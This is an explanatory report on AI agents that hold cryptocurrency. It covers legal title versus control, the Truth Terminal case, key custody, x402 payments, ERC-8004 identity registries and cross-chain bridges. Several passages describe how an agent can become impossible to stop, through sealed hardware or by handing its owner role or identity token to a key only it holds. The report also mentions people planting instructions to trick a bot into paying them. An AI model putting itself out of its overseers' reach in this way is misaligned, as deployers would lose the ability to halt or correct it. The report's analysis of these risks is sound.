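# AI Agents That Own Digital Assets, and the Economic Risks of Letting Them Accumulate Value

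## What it means for an AI agent to own digital assets

An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that plans and uses software tools to pursue a goal, with little or no human approval of each step. Its deployer is the person or organisation that sets it running and gives it its goal and first funds. Since about 2024, a growing number of deployers have given agents access to cryptocurrency, and some of these agents now pay for services, trade and move money without anyone confirming each transfer. Whether such an agent owns what is in its wallet, as people often say it does, depends on what "own" means and on how blockchains record who has what.

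### Blockchains, keys and wallets

A blockchain is a ledger of transfers that many computers keep in identical copies. The computers follow a fixed procedure to agree on each new batch of entries, after which no single computer can erase an entry. The ledger lists balances by address, a string of characters, rather than by name. An ordinary address has a private key, a secret number that authorises transfers from it.

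Suppose an agent's address holds $50 worth of tokens and the agent has to pay two cents for a weather forecast. Its software writes a message such as "move 0.02 from this address to that one", then uses the private key to compute a signature, a number that nobody without the key could produce. The network's computers check the signature, check that the balance covers the payment, and add the transfer to the ledger. Nobody checks who or what signed the message. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reduces owning a bitcoin to being the recipient address in a correctly signed message on the Bitcoin blockchain.

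A wallet is the software and keys someone uses to control the assets at one or more addresses. A smart contract is a program on the blockchain that can hold assets and pay them out by fixed rules, such as "release no more than 20 dollars a day". The new payment protocols for agents overwhelmingly use stablecoins, according to Allen and colleagues. Stablecoins are tokens that aim to keep a fixed value, usually one US dollar, so an agent can work with stable prices.

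A private key is only a number, so anyone who has seen it can copy it. Several people and programs can therefore control an agent's address at once without the ledger showing it. Transfers are also final. Marino and Juels (2025) explain in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* that a bank can often reverse a payment to the wrong person, but a blockchain has no institution with the power to do so.

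### Title, control and benefit

"Own" can mean at least three things. Legal title is the claim a court will enforce. Whoever has it can sue to recover the asset from a thief, and that person's creditors can pursue the asset. Control is the practical power to move the asset. Benefit means getting richer when the asset gains value, or having it spent for one's own purposes.

Title, control and benefit are already sometimes split between different parties. A trustee holds title to a fund and controls it, while the beneficiary benefits from it. A thief with a stolen private key has control and, for a while, the benefit, but never title. When an agent signs its own transfers, this separation becomes routine. Suppose a deployer funds a trading agent with 10,000 dollars, and the agent misreads a price and spends it all on a worthless token. The deployer legally owned the money and bears the loss,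 but the agent made the decision and signed the transfer. The ledger shows a valid transfer but doesn't record whether the deployer wanted it.

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) calls standard private keys a poor fit for autonomous agents because whoever possesses the key has unilateral control of the assets. Better identity checks between machines would not solve this problem by themselves. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out that current technical protocols can establish that an agent exists and had technical authorisation to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted its authority.

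The Digital Assets (Scotland) Act 2026, which Blycha and colleagues discuss, presumes that whoever controls a digital asset owns it, unless someone proves otherwise. This works well enough when a person holds the key, but its effect is less clear when the key is held inside a program, because an AI agent has no legal status of its own and so cannot be an owner. A court would presumably look for a human or a company behind the agent. Whether the law should ever treat an agent as a legal person is a separate question.

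### Three ways of giving an agent money

The most cautious arrangement is an allowance, in which the money stays in a person's or company's account and the agent may spend it within limits. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* lists the limits that should be included: spending caps, time limits, restrictions on which assets the agent may touch, lists of approved recipients, thresholds above which a human must approve, and emergency revocation. On a blockchain, the deployer can write these rules into a smart account, a wallet that is itself a smart contract. An allowance doesn't require a blockchain, since several conventional payment companies already let agents buy things through existing card networks or bank accounts. The account holder keeps title and benefit, and the agent has only limited control, which the holder can revoke.

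A deployer can also give the agent its own treasury while keeping a way to take it back. The agent has its own address and signs its own transactions, but the deployer keeps a copy of the key, has an override in the smart account, or runs the server the agent depends on. The agent controls the assets day to day, subject to the deployer's final control. Many products sold as making agents "autonomous" work this way, and Allen and colleagues object to the word. They distinguish intelligence autonomy, which is acting on one's own perception and learning, from execution autonomy, which is resistance to tampering and shutdown. A wallet provides neither, since it only lets software transact without a human approving each step, which they call automation, and an operator can still switch the machine off.

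The deployer can take back only what is still in the treasury. If the agent has already paid out the money, recovering the key will not bring it back.

Under the remaining arrangement, no person holds the keys. An agent can run inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor designed to keep even the machine's operator from reading or altering its contents. If the software generates the private key there and never releases it, only the agent can sign transactions, barring a weakness in the design. Marino and Juels describe a partnership between ElizaOS, a framework for building crypto agents, and the blockchain network Oasis that lets developers deploy agents on a network of these sealed processors. They warn that if an agent is decentralised in this way, or operates under a pseudonym, it may be impossible in principle to identify or disable it. Allen and colleagues call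 programs that nobody can shut down "unstoppable autonomous agents".

Assets in that position are ownerless in practice, because an agent controls them and no identifiable person controls the agent. Somebody may still have title, perhaps the deployer who put in the first funds, but title is of little use to a person who cannot move the asset or make anyone else move it. However, outsiders have to trust that nobody kept a copy of the key and that the hardware works as its maker promises. Some assets can also be frozen by a third party who doesn't have the key. Circle and Tether, which issue the stablecoins USDC and USDT, can and do freeze tokens in response to sanctions requests. They could freeze the stablecoins, but not the bitcoin, of an agent that nobody can switch off.

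### Truth Terminal, the "AI agent millionaire"

The best-known case of an AI agent with a fortune is Truth Terminal, a bot that Andy Ayrey, an artist and web designer in New Zealand, released on the social network X in June 2024. *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent* (Lazar, 2024) recounts that Ayrey trained an open-weight Llama model on conversations with a version of Anthropic's Claude Opus and let it post largely freely. Ayrey filtered out racism and chose which posts it would reply to. Many of its posts promoted a joke religion from his earlier experiments with conversations between chatbots.

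The first money arrived in July 2024, when the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen began talking with the bot and offered a grant of about 50,000 dollars in bitcoin. In its posts, the bot listed uses for the money: a better processor, 10,000 to 15,000 dollars for further training, 20,000 to 30,000 for "financial security", and a stipend for its creator. Daily Dot reported at the time that Andreessen had sent 0.866 bitcoin "to the bot—or to Ayrey", and that it was unclear whether the bot was interacting with the wallet at all. Whoever controlled the wallet then moved most of the money through a series of other wallets. A later timeline, *Truth Terminal*, records the grant as going to Ayrey's own wallet.

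The fortune came from a memecoin, a cryptocurrency based on an internet joke, whose price depends largely on hype among small investors. On the evening of 10 October 2024, the bot posted about an invented species, "Goatseus Maximus". About an hour later, by the same timeline, an X user told it about a new token of that name, GOAT, which an anonymous person had created. An X user also invited the bot to share a Solana blockchain address where people could send it tokens, and it replied with one. According to *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024), the token's total market value passed 500 million dollars in just over a week.

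According to Lazar, the bot's wallet held about 1.93 million GOAT, worth just over $1 million when the price first peaked at $0.52. The price then plunged because someone took a spelling mistake as proof that a human was writing the posts. It recovered to $0.85, which valued all GOAT at nearly $900 million, and was around $0.70 on 25 October. The bot's holding was then worth about $1.35 million on paper, though a large sale of a memecoin can lower its price.

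Accounts differ on whether the bot promoted the coin on its own. The Information reported that it did so unprompted by Ayrey. According to the timeline in *Truth Terminal*, Ayrey asked the bot directly whether it endorsed GOAT, and the bot endorsed it twelve minutes later. The timeline is the more specific account, and in it the bot was answering a question from the person who ran it.

There is much less doubt about who controlled the wallet. Many people tried to trick the bot into sending them money by planting instructions in messages to it. Lazar calls these attempts pointless because the bot "can only act through Ayrey". ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder* relayed a post in October 2024 in which Ayrey described the wallet as "managed by me", pending transfer to a trust or similar entity, and promised not to change the token holdings until a transparent form of governance was in place.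 The first AI agent millionaire therefore did not sign its own transfers, and had less control over its money than a shopping agent that can spend a twenty-dollar allowance.

At this stage, whoever controlled an agent's wallet probably had legal title to its contents. Lazar notes that law and morality both currently treat an agent as software that its deployer operates, and doubts that the American tax authorities would be persuaded by a plan to give the bot legal authority over its wallet. On that view, Ayrey owned the coins in 2024, though a court might have considered what the senders intended.

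In early 2025 Ayrey moved the assets into a foundation. ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* reports that the foundation manages the bot's wallets and intellectual property. That January a financial committee and Ayrey agreed to sell part of the bot's holding of another memecoin, Fartcoin, to an anonymous buyer, who could not resell it in a way that would move the market. Part of the proceeds was used to buy more GOAT. CoinGape's *GOAT Price Pumps 16 as Truth Terminal Dumps Fartcoin for Goatseus Maximus* adds that Ayrey had assembled a council of humans to act as the bot's agents and advocates, and compared the structure to a guardianship or conservatorship. The comparison describes the aim better than the legal position, because a guardian looks after property for someone who can legally own it, and the bot cannot. Ayrey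 called the foundation a short-term solution and said the eventual goal was an autonomous Truth Terminal.

The benefit is the most scattered of the three. The foundation can pay for staff, grants and processors, which serves the project. Ayrey separately held 1.25 million GOAT, worth over 800,000 dollars in late October 2024, but described the tokens as gifts and reported not trading them since the hype began. Other holders gained or lost with the price. In the Collective Intelligence Project's interview *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, Ayrey said the model had "persuaded me" to take actions on its behalf. An agent without a key can still influence where money goes if its output persuades the person who has the key. This influence is weaker than control, but limits on a wallet will not prevent it.

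### Does an agent need money of its own?

The usual argument for giving agents blockchain wallets starts from the fact that they cannot open bank accounts on their own. Banks must identify their customers, and *The Agent Economy* (2026) notes that an agent has no birth certificate, passport or government-recognised identity. Without a legal entity to sponsor it, an agent cannot use traditional financial services. Even with a shell company or trust, it still depends on human directors or beneficiaries. It can get a blockchain address without applying to anyone, because software generates a key and derives the address from it.

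Digital assets also appeal because agents can use them for small payments. The designers of the web reserved an error code, 402, for "Payment Required", and expected browsers to pay for pages as people read them, but this never caught on. Allen and colleagues attribute the failure less to fees than to the tedium of deciding whether each page is worth a few cents. An agent can make thousands of such decisions under a policy that its user sets once. Blockchains also run around the clock, which suits software that does the same, although their reliability varies. Bitcoin has gone well over a decade without a major outage, while some other chains have failed repeatedly.

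None of this shows that an agent needs its own funds. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Need Permissioned Funding Sources. Not Company Bank Accounts* (2026) argues that companies are wrong to assume that it does, and that the agent needs permission to spend instead. Under the arrangement it describes, the treasury department keeps the company's cash in one place, and the software gets programmable authority to create approved obligations. A control layer determines the agent's identity, limits, counterparties and purpose, and chooses the means of payment at the moment of purchase. Virtual cards, bank transfers and stablecoins become interchangeable ways to make the payment. Allen and colleagues, who are far from hostile to cryptocurrency, concede much of this. They acknowledge that agents can and do use centralised finance through software, and they ask the industry to measure the advantages of blockchain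 payments for agents instead of only showing that such payments work. They do grant blockchains the distinctive advantage of neutrality, meaning that the network treats an agent's transaction like anyone else's and is hard to censor.

PYMNTS has the stronger argument when a company is buying supplies or a person is booking travel. There is already an account and someone answerable for it, and moving a large balance to the agent's own address mostly adds ways to lose it. A small balance is different, because keeping twenty dollars in a separate wallet is a crude but good way to cap spending. The argument for giving an agent its own money gets stronger as the sponsor becomes less involved, such as when the agent is supposed to cover its own costs or keep running after its deployer has lost interest. But in those cases it is also hardest to say who has title to the money, and there may be nobody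 left to take it back.

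## How an agent holds and spends assets

Anyone who can produce a valid signature can spend an agent's money, so a deployer's most important choice is where to keep the private key. Four common designs differ in who can sign, who can stop a payment, and what an intruder gains by taking over the agent or the computer it runs on.

| Where the key is | Who can sign | Who can stop a payment | If the agent or its host is compromised |
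|---|---|---|---|
| In a file the agent can read | The agent and anyone who has seen the key | Nobody, once the signed transfer is on the blockchain | The intruder can take everything at the address |
| With a provider, whole or in shares | The provider, or enough shareholders acting together | The provider, unless the others can sign without it | The intruder can request any payment the provider's rules allow |
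| In a smart account, with a limited key for the agent | The agent within its limits, the owner without them | The account's code, or the owner by revoking the agent's key | The intruder can spend up to the limits until the key expires or the owner revokes it |
| Sealed in a trusted execution environment | Only the program inside | The program's own rules, or the host by switching off the machine | The host cannot read the key, but a deceived agent will still sign |

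### Who holds the key

The easiest way to let an agent spend assets is to give it the private key. Agent instructions in Implexa's *ERC-8004* require a private key in a hidden file or in an environment variable, a setting that programs on the machine can read. Algithami (2026), in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, a survey of 317 works, contrasts such a key with a web service login, which the service can cancel or restrict. An ordinary blockchain address has no such controls, and according to Rock'n'Block's *How EIP-7702 Works*, it also lacks spending limits and temporary keys. An owner who suspects the key has been stolen can only try to move the assets before the thief does.

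Some agent software checks its own transactions. ElizaOS, for example, scores the risk of a proposed operation and blocks it if the score falls below a set threshold (Romandini, Mazzocca and colleagues, 2025, *SoK*). This can catch a bad trade, but it offers little protection against an intruder on the host, who can copy the key and sign with other software.

With a provider, the agent has a login instead of a key. To make a payment, it sends a request to the provider, which checks it against the deployer's rules before signing. Providers can also split the key. In a two-of-three scheme, for example, the deployer, the provider and a backup service each hold a share, and any two of them can sign together without ever assembling the whole key. Algithami presents these threshold schemes as a response to the danger of a single stolen key. Because the deployer and the backup service can pay without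 the provider, the scheme also protects the deployer if the provider goes bankrupt, but it means the provider can't block a payment that the other two agree to sign.

A smart account puts the rules on the blockchain. Ethereum, the network where most of these designs originated, has two standards for this. Under ERC-4337, the account is a contract from the start. The agent signs a request, a relay service submits it, and the account's code checks both the signature and the rules before paying. Different keys can have different powers over the account. According to *ACP-209*, by Buttolph, Schlosberg and colleagues, EIP-7702 lets an existing ordinary address adopt a contract's code while keeping its balance, and has been active on Ethereum since May 2025. OpenZeppelin's *EOA Delegation* explains that the two standards can work together to let someone else pay the network fees.

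Ethereum's EIP-7702 specification gives examples of what a weaker sub-key might allow: spending only certain tokens, using only one application, or spending up to 1% of the balance per day. A thief who stole a 1% key to a 10,000-dollar treasury could take at most 100 dollars on the first day. If nobody noticed for 30 days, the total loss could reach about 2,600 dollars, so such keys should also expire.

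Anyone with the address's original private key can override these limits. Fluent's *EIP-7702* notes that temporary keys come from whatever contract the address adopts, not from the standard itself, and that the owner can replace or clear that contract at any time. If a deployer sets a daily cap but leaves the original key where the agent can read it, the agent can bypass the cap. A further Ethereum proposal would let an account permanently disable its original key, but contracts that check signatures themselves, as some tokens do, would still not automatically reject that key.

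When the key is sealed in a trusted execution environment, the hardware can also issue certificates about what it is running. According to *The Agent Economy*, such a certificate can establish that the code matches an expected fingerprint, that the environment is genuine, and that secrets such as private keys have not been exposed. A stranger can check these before sending the agent money. The certificate cannot establish that the program makes good decisions. Similarly, Allen and colleagues note that a trusted computer can prove that a weather report came from a particular website, but not that the report is correct. An agent that reads a false price could therefore sign a ruinous trade even if the hardware certifies that it ran as written.

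The host can still unplug the machine, which stops the payments. If no other machine has the key, nobody can then move the money, including the people who deposited it. Developers can avoid this by letting other sealed machines take over, but then no single host can stop the agent.

In many products, the agent only drafts transactions for a person to approve. For agents that sign transactions themselves, *What is ERC-8004?* (Singh, 2026), a guide from the blockchain infrastructure company Alchemy, recommends signing access with a limited scope and duration instead of a raw private key. This seems right for almost any agent with an identifiable owner. The other designs mostly give the owner less protection in exchange for convenience or for the agent's independence from the owner.

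### One x402 payment, step by step

An agent can pay for online services, such as a two-cent weather forecast, through x402, a protocol that uses the web's previously unused "Payment Required" code. Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, introduced x402 in May 2025. OpenZeppelin (2026) reports that the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open software projects, now governs it.

1. The agent requests the forecast from the weather service's server, much as a browser requests a page.
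2. The server answers with code 402 and its terms. *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* (2026) gives the network, asset, amount and recipient as examples. Here the price is 0.02 USDC on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase launched.
3. The agent's wallet signs an authorisation for that amount to that recipient, with a period of validity and a one-time number that prevents anyone from using it twice. The agent then repeats its request with the authorisation attached. No money has moved yet.
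4. The server forwards the authorisation to a facilitator, a service that checks the signature and whether the payer has enough money.
5. The server prepares the forecast and asks the facilitator to settle. The facilitator submits the authorisation to the blockchain, pays the network fee and returns a transaction reference. The USDC contract moves the two cents, and the server delivers the forecast.

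The facilitator submits the payment that the agent has signed, but it never has the agent's key. It can fail to submit the payment, but it cannot raise the price or redirect the money, because either change would invalidate the signature. The ledger lists the facilitator's address as the sender, so it is easy to mistake the facilitator for the payer. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (2026) distinguishes the facilitator from the payer who signed and from the operator, who may control many payer wallets.

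Steps 4 and 5 are separate for speed, but a payer who passes the check may have spent the money before settlement. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026) traces classes of bugs to this separation. *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* analyzed deployed facilitators and found that many broke its security rules for checking and settling payments.

No person takes part in any of the five steps. Hodge (2026) observes in *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain tracing company TRM Labs, that this leaves no place for a confirmation step or a review queue. This is true between the signature and the settlement, but before the signature a provider can still refuse to sign and a smart account can still apply its limits. An x402 payment is therefore about as well supervised as the wallet it comes from.

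The two-cent forecast uses the simplest of three payment schemes, called "exact". *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad, 2026) describes the other two. Under "upto", the agent authorises a maximum, perhaps one dollar for an AI model's answer, and the seller charges for actual use. Under "batch-settlement", the agent deposits money once and signs a voucher for each request, and the seller redeems many vouchers in a single transaction. All three schemes depend on the buyer's signature and the seller's own accounts. None has a hold that lapses if the seller fails to deliver, and a refund is a new payment that the seller must choose to make.

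This is acceptable for buying a forecast but not for booking a hotel room. Coinbase and the shopping platform Shopify have built an escrow contract that holds the buyer's money and lets the buyer reclaim it after a deadline if the seller has not been paid. Mohammadkhani and colleagues propose coordinating that deadline with the seller's booking system. The seller must issue the booking early enough for the payment to reach the blockchain before the hold expires. Otherwise a hotel could confirm a room just as the guest reclaimed the money. The escrow still requires trust, because an operator decides when to release the money to the seller. In the planned deployment, that operator is XDC AI, where all three authors work. They have not yet measured a working version.

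Three other protocols deal with different parts of a purchase:

- AP2, which Google started and gave to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body, in April 2026, records consent through signed "mandates" for the user's goal and spending cap, the agent's chosen basket and the final charge.
- ACP, from OpenAI and the payment company Stripe, standardises the checkout messages between an agent and a shop, and leaves charges and refunds to a conventional payment processor.
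- MPP, from Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo, is the closest to x402, since software uses it to pay for services directly, but it can settle in ordinary currency as well as stablecoins.

An agent could use more than one of these in the same purchase. AP2 does not specify how money moves on a blockchain, so a mandate can accompany a payment made by other means. But a cap in a mandate only works if someone involved in the payment checks it, whereas a smart account enforces its own cap.

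### What an agent's public identity proves

A seller can confirm from a valid signature that a buyer can pay, but a buyer needs other evidence that an unfamiliar agent will do the work. ERC-8004 is meant to provide that evidence through public registries that no single company controls. According to Singh, authors from MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase proposed it in August 2025. The standard defines three registries, two of which have been running on Ethereum since January 2026.

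The identity registry gives each agent a numbered non-fungible token (NFT), a unique ledger entry that its holder can transfer. The token points to a file listing the agent's name, description and services. Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Identity Registry* (2026) describes two addresses for each agent. One belongs to the owner, who holds the token there and can sell it or rewrite the file. The other is the agent's wallet, which signs the agent's everyday actions and which the owner can replace without giving up the token.

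The reputation registry lets any address rate any agent, except that an agent's owner and authorised operators cannot rate their own. A validation registry should eventually record independent checks, such as another party rerunning the job, but Singh reports that its developers have withdrawn it for rework.

Registration proves less than the word "identity" suggests. Ethereum's *ERC-8004* acknowledges that the standard can tie a file to a registered agent but cannot guarantee that the advertised capabilities work or are harmless. Registration also does not show which person or company is behind the agent, or that the agent uses AI.

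*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li et al., 2026) examined all 173,473 agent registrations on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had both a valid file and at least one declared service. On Ethereum, 53% had never pointed to a file. Some registrations without a file may be names that people reserved for later, but agents that did not add a file within a day of registering rarely added one afterwards.

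The ratings are worse. On each of the three blockchains, at least 98.7% had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. Reviewers might have been real customers who didn't attach a receipt, so the researchers also checked reviewers' payment histories on Base and found that only 6.2% had ever sent USDC by the method x402 uses.

Ratings are also easy to manipulate. The registry's summary function takes a plain average, and its scores have no fixed scale. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, a single new rating of (*n* + 1)*t* − *nm* moves the average to any target *t*. The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000, well within the range the contract accepts, would have reduced its score to zero.

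Capping ratings at 100 helps only a little. To raise an agent's average from *m* to *t*, an attacker then needs *n*(*t* − *m*)/(100 − *t*) perfect ratings, rounded up, where *n* is the number of ratings the agent already has. An agent with four ratings that average 85 needs two perfect ratings to reach 90. Xiong and colleagues found that the median agent needed one, which typically cost from a quarter of a cent on Base to five and a half cents on Ethereum.

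Many reviewers appear to be the same people using different addresses. The researchers traced which address first funded each reviewer, and flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base as members of coordinated groups. A shared funder does not prove coordination, since one company can fund many customers' wallets. But the largest groups also repeated the same scores and labels across long runs of agents, which looks more like automation than real customers' reviews. Removing the flagged ratings would leave 86.8% of rated agents on Base with no usable rating.

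Defenders of the standard can fairly reply that it was never presented as a reliable score. It publishes raw ratings for other services to filter, for instance by counting only reviews with a payment receipt. Such filtering could work, but so few reviews have receipts that most agents would be left with no reviews. *AgentValve* (2026) adds that even a sound score does not limit how much a buyer may lose by relying on it. An agent could earn a high rating on two-cent forecasts and then accept a 5,000-dollar order that it never fulfils.

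The identity is also only partly portable. Many services can read the same record, but Singh notes that an agent with a good reputation on Base starts with none on Arbitrum, another blockchain. And because a new model can change an agent's behaviour overnight, its old ratings may no longer apply.

### Selling an agent with its money

*ERC-6551* (Windle, Giang and colleagues, 2023), an older standard, gives a token its own account. It was designed for uses such as a game character that carries its own possessions. Its registry computes the account's address from the token's contract, the token's number and a few other values, so people can send assets there before anyone has created the account. The account belongs permanently to that one token. When someone requests a payment from the account, its code looks up the token's current holder and follows that holder's instructions.

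An ERC-8004 identity is a standard NFT, so it can have such an account. Suppose a developer runs a research agent with 300 good ratings. The agent keeps its treasury of 8,000 USDC in the account attached to its identity token, and another 200 USDC in the wallet it uses for daily spending. The developer sells the token for $9,000.

The sale is one transfer on the ledger. The 8,000 USDC stays at the same address, but the buyer now controls the account. The ratings are recorded under the agent's number, so they also pass to the buyer with the token. The identity registry automatically erases the listed wallet, and the buyer has to authorise a new one. Erasing the old wallet from the registry protects the buyer from its signatures, but the buyer doesn't receive the 200 USDC in it because the seller still has the key.

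The transfer does not include the program. The model, its instructions and the server are outside the blockchain, and the buyer gets them only if the seller provides them. The buyer could instead connect the identity to a cheaper model or a fraudulent service. Customers who look up the agent would see the same number and 300 ratings, and would notice the change of owner only if they also checked its history.

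Buyers also face risks. In the forum discussion of *ERC-6551*, one participant imagined a seller who empties a valuable token's account just before the sale goes through. The standard recommends that each account publish a value that changes whenever the account does, so a marketplace could cancel the sale if that value has changed. The standard also permits accounts that accept signers other than the token's holder, so a buyer would need to check that the seller's agent can no longer sign for the account.

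A newer proposal, Ethereum's *ERC-8217*, could make such sales harder to notice. It would bind an agent's identity to another NFT, such as a character in a collection, so that whoever holds the character controls the agent. Selling the character would not move the identity token, so the ownership record in the identity registry would not change, and anyone watching that record would miss the sale. The old wallet would presumably not be erased automatically either.

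### How hard an agent is to stop

Suppose a deployer wants to stop a trading agent that has begun to lose money. If a provider has the only key, contacting the provider may be enough. With a smart account, the deployer can revoke the agent's key in one transaction without moving the funds. If the agent reads its key from a file on a rented server, the deployer must shut down the server and also move the funds, because a copy of the key may exist elsewhere. If the only key is inside sealed hardware, the deployer may have nothing to revoke and would have to find and switch off every machine that can run the agent.

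The model and its trades could be the same in every case, so testing how an agent behaves reveals little about whether anyone can stop it. That can also change while the agent is running. The owner of a smart account can transfer the owner's role to a key inside a trusted execution environment, leaving the same address and balance with no human in charge. Similarly, if the deployer transfers the identity token to a wallet whose key only the agent can use, the agent holds the token that controls its own treasury.

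## How assets move between blockchains and platforms

An agent with 500 USDC on Ethereum cannot buy a two-cent forecast from a weather service that accepts payment only on Base. Algithami observes that agents on blockchains rarely work with a single network, so many will face this problem. The deployer can move the money to Base in several ways, but each depends on the honesty and competence of an additional party.

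### Why a token cannot simply be sent across

A token is an entry in one blockchain's ledger. USDC on Ethereum is a list of balances in a contract there, and USDC on Base is a separate list in a separate contract. The computers that run Base check transfers against Base's ledger and cannot change Ethereum's. An agent can use the same private key, and often the same address, on both networks, but it has a separate balance on each.

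Bridges are systems that let people use value from one blockchain on another. Before Base can credit the agent for tokens it gave up on Ethereum, someone has to report that the agent gave them up. *Lessons Not Learned* (Ahmadvand, Dobaczewski and Bouzerand, 2026), a study of thefts from bridges, starts from this fact. The report may come from one company or from a group of signers who vote. Bridges also differ in what they do with the report, and this largely determines who loses money if the report is false.

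### Locking an asset and issuing a wrapped token

In the lock-and-mint design, the agent sends its tokens to the bridge's contract on Ethereum, which locks them. The bridge's signers then sign a message confirming the deposit. A contract on Base checks the signatures and issues the same number of wrapped tokens, each representing one locked token. To reverse the transfer, the agent destroys its wrapped tokens, the signers confirm this, and the Ethereum contract releases the originals.

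The holder of wrapped tokens has to trust the signers, the bridge's code and anyone with the power to replace that code. If the signers confirm a deposit that nobody made, a thief receives unbacked wrapped tokens. If they confirm that wrapped tokens were destroyed when they were not, the thief receives the original tokens. Ronin, a bridge built for an online game, was programmed to release funds when five of its nine signers approved. *Bridging the Cybersecurity Gap Between Web2 and Web3* (2026) reports that an attacker who had obtained five keys took about $615 million in March 2022.

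This trust has to last as long as the agent holds the wrapped token, so the agent can still lose its money months after a safe transfer.

### Destroying a token and reissuing it

Circle issues USDC, so it can create genuine USDC on any network it supports and avoid wrapped tokens. Under its Cross-Chain Transfer Protocol (CCTP), a contract on Ethereum destroys the agent's 500 USDC. Circle's service observes this and signs a statement. The agent or a helper submits the statement to a contract on Base, which creates 500 new USDC at the agent's address. This keeps the total supply unchanged without locking tokens in a vault that attackers could rob.

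The user has to trust Circle, but anyone holding USDC already relies on Circle to exchange it for dollars. If Circle stopped signing after the agent had given up its USDC on Ethereum, the agent would have to wait to receive it on Base. A theft of Circle's signing keys would be much worse, because the thief could create USDC with no dollars behind it. Unless Circle covered the shortfall, it would affect everyone holding USDC, including people who had never used a bridge.

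CCTP already moves large sums, though not because of agents. In August 2026, a single CCTP contract on the Arbitrum network received about $2.3 billion from 34,577 payers, according to Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026).

### Paying a dealer on the far side

An agent can move USDC from Ethereum to Base through a dealer that already has money on both networks. For example, the agent places 500 USDC in an escrow contract on Ethereum and asks for at least 499 on Base within ten minutes. The dealer sends 499 of its own USDC to the agent's address on Base, then claims the 500 from escrow once someone has confirmed the delivery. The dealer earns one dollar, minus its costs, for advancing the money. In some services, a shared pool supplies the money instead of a dealer. Chainlink's *Understanding Cross-Chain Bridge Hacks and Security Standards* describes pools of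 native assets on several chains, which let a user deposit on one chain and withdraw on another.

The agent depends on the escrow contract working and on delivery being confirmed truthfully. If no dealer accepts the order, a well-designed escrow returns the money after the deadline. If someone falsely confirms delivery, a dishonest dealer can take the 500 USDC and send nothing. After a successful delivery, the agent holds ordinary USDC, so a later theft from the bridge harms the dealers and the people who funded the pool, not the agent. Chainflip, which swaps assets between networks out of shared vaults, suffered such a theft on 21 November 2026. An attacker authorised withdrawals from its Bitcoin and Ethereum vaults and took about $12 million, according to DefiLlama's *Crypto Hacks* (2026), a running list of thefts.

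A customer can also use a conventional cryptocurrency exchange, depositing USDC on one network and withdrawing it on another. The customer trusts the exchange with the whole amount in between.

For an agent that needs to pay a bill on another network, CCTP or a dealer seems the better choice, because most of the risk ends within minutes. But CCTP only moves USDC, and a dealer must already hold the wanted asset on the destination network. For less common tokens, a wrapped version may be the only one available.

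### When a wrapped dollar has 60 cents behind it

Suppose a bridge has $100 million locked on Ethereum and has issued 100 million wrapped dollars on other networks. A thief takes $40 million from the vault. Nothing changes on the other networks, where holders still have 100 million wrapped dollars, but only $60 million remains to pay them:

(100 − 40) / 100 = 0.60

Each wrapped dollar now has 60 cents behind it. If the operator closes the vault and shares out what is left, an agent with 10,000 wrapped dollars gets $6,000. If the operator puts in $20 million of its own, the backing rises to 80 cents.

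If the vault instead keeps paying a full dollar to whoever asks first, the losses fall on those who redeem late. After holders have redeemed 30 million wrapped dollars, $30 million is left for the other 70 million, or about 43 cents each. After 60 million, the vault is empty and the remaining 40 million wrapped dollars are worthless unless someone pays to restore them. The average loss is 40%, but some holders lose nothing and others lose everything, so everyone has a reason to redeem before the others.

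A thief can cause the same loss without breaking into the vault. If the thief tricks the bridge into issuing 40 million extra wrapped dollars, there are 140 million claims on $100 million, or 71 cents each. Once the thief redeems the false ones at full value, the vault has $60 million left to back the honest holders' 100 million wrapped dollars, or 60 cents each. A small theft of this kind hit CyberConnect, a social networking project, on 21 November 2026. According to DefiLlama, an attacker created 5.2 million unbacked CYBER tokens on the Solana network and redeemed them for genuine ones locked on Ethereum. The project said its treasury would cover the full amount.

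The market price may be above 60 cents if traders expect a rescue, or below it if they fear another theft. An agent that looks only at its balance will not notice the change in price, because it still has 10,000 tokens. A spending limit that counts tokens instead of their market value has the same weakness.

### What bridges have lost

The worst year for bridge hacks was 2022. Protos' *Bridge hacks back in vogue* (2026) reports that six bridges lost a combined $1.9 billion that year. By October, bridges accounted for 64% of the year's losses to cryptocurrency hackers, according to the analytics firm Chainalysis (reported in Fortune, 2022).

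Ahmadvand and colleagues catalogued 72 incidents from June 2021 to July 2026, with losses of $3.52 billion. By 6 December 2026, DefiLlama listed $3.715 billion in bridge losses, about 13% of its total for all cryptocurrency thefts. The two lists do not count exactly the same things, so the difference between their totals reflects more than the losses since July.

The number of attacks has risen again. The catalogue lists 22 incidents in the first seven months of 2026, compared with 19 in all of 2022, but most of the recent ones were small. DEXTools' *Crypto Bridge Hacks Top $340 Million in 2026* (2026) reports that the security firm PeckShield counted 14 exploits costing $340.7 million up to 1 June, and a single theft accounted for $292 million of that.

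These totals use the value at the time of the theft and generally don't subtract later recoveries. They also don't measure the risk of a single transfer, which would require knowing how much money crossed safely.

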